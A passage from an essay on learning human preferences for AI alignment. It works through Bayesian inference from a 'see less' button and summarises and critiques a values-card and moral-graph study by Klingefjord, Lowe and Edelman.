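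One evening she presses a button marked "see less of this". Suppose that users press it in 5 percent of sessions if they endorse the interest and in 30 percent if they disown it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ana disowns the interest becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86$$

A second press in another session would raise the probability to 97 percent if the sessions are independent. Pressing the button can provide evidence of a second-order preference that clicks don't, because it changes the options Ana will choose from later. Choices from a fixed menu can't distinguish a second-order preference from an ordinary one.

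A session without a press is weaker evidence. It lowers the probability of "disowned" from 50 to 42 percent, and ten such sessions in a row lower it to about 5 percent. But if four users in ten have never noticed the button, whatever they think of gossip, ten sessions without a press lower the probability only to 35 percent. A designer who forgets about those users will wrongly conclude that many people endorse habits they would like to lose.

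The two explanations also leave out other reasons for pressing the button. Ana might be bored with gossip. If bored users also press in 30 percent of sessions, and the learner starts with equal odds on all three explanations, one press raises "disowned" and "bored" to only 46 percent each. Her later clicks would help tell them apart, because a bored user should stop choosing gossip when it appears, while someone who keeps pressing the button and keeps watching is more likely to be in conflict with herself. Even then, she might have no objection to her interest and just want less gossip.

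Audience effects weaken the evidence further. If Ana shares the account with her sister, she may press the button to avoid looking shallow. Suppose an audience raises the rate of pressing to 20 percent among users who endorse the interest and 35 percent among those who disown it. One press then makes it only 64 percent likely that Ana disowns the interest. A learner without information about the sister will still calculate that probability as 86 percent.

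The error could do harm when people hide an interest they endorse. A teenager who watches videos about a religion her parents reject might press "see less" whenever they are in the room. If the system treats this as her true preference, it will help her parents suppress something she cares about. A designer could ask the question privately and check whether people answer differently when they think nobody will see. But some people will also want to look good to the system, or to themselves.

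A designer also has to estimate the 5 and 30 percent, which requires a group of users whose attitudes are already known. Asking those users relies on the same kind of self-report that the button was supposed to check, and if other people label the users' attitudes, the labels also reflect what the raters themselves approve of. Given these numbers, Bayes' rule gives how much a press should change the learner's beliefs, but the numbers contain the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows is unavoidable.

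### Asking for the reasons

A learner could also ask Ana what she cares about when she chooses. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the reasons that a preference ordering leaves out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, an earlier project that shares an author with *Full-Stack Alignment*. They used a chatbot to interview people, then asked them to compare the values that came out of the interviews.

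"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, provided that attending to them is part of living well for that person and not just a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check expresses a value. To find a person's values, the paper uses a chatbot that asks about choices the person has made, or about people they admire, and then writes a short "values card" that the person can edit.

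The interview is meant to find the values behind slogans. If someone begins with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they attended to when making them. The interview can also distinguish values that share a name. One person who values honesty may attend to the strength of the evidence for a claim, while another attends to whether their words feel true to who they are.

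Next, the researchers connect the cards in a "moral graph". A link from one value to another means that most of the people asked think the second is wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. A value is "wiser" if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else that matters.

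This partly resembles Sen's metaranking, since people compare values and not just outcomes. But each comparison concerns one context and comes with a reason, and nobody has to rank everything. The researchers find the leading values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B and another judges value D wiser than A, the first judgment also adds to D's support, which a simple vote count would miss.

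Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants considered how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent produced a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle.

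Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the graph was fair even if it did not put their own value first. About 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. On the abortion question, a value from a woman who had considered having an abortion rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are, though it is only one example.

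These results are encouraging evidence that people will accept such a process, but weaker evidence that the cards record what people valued beforehand. GPT-4 wrote the cards, and people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted and defended answers they had never given. Language models also tend to attribute better motives to people than other people do, so a card may state a nobler reason than the person had.

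The links between values raise a similar worry. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether those people had become wiser. The prompts instructed the model to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method susceptible to the model's biases. Participants may also have called a change wise because they approved of the new value. One check would be to have the model write an equally persuasive story about the reverse change and count how many participants judge both changes wise.

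The study tested how to collect and compare values, and left training a model on the graph to later work. It also combined many people's judgments about how a chatbot should answer, while Ana's problem lies within one person. But the interview could still help her. If asked what she pays attention to on a good evening on the balcony, she might describe the moment when small talk stops and somebody admits what is worrying them. The cigarette would then be mostly a means to that kind of company, which she could find elsewhere.

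The chatbot could question her wish to quit in the same way. She might say that she wants to have the breath to play football with her niece, or she might have no reason beyond the slogan that smokers are weak. Neither level gets priority by default in this interview, which resembles Watson's proposal to ask people what they think is worth doing. A learner that knew her reasons for both desires could also make better predictions about new situations. For example, it could suggest a walk with her friends, an option that doesn't appear in a simple ranking of smoking and abstaining.

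The definition of a value still favours some desires over others, because it counts only what a person wants to uphold, honour or cherish, or finds beautiful, good or true. Ana may also just like the taste of tobacco after dinner. Heathwood would count that pleasure towards her well-being, but it might never appear on a card.
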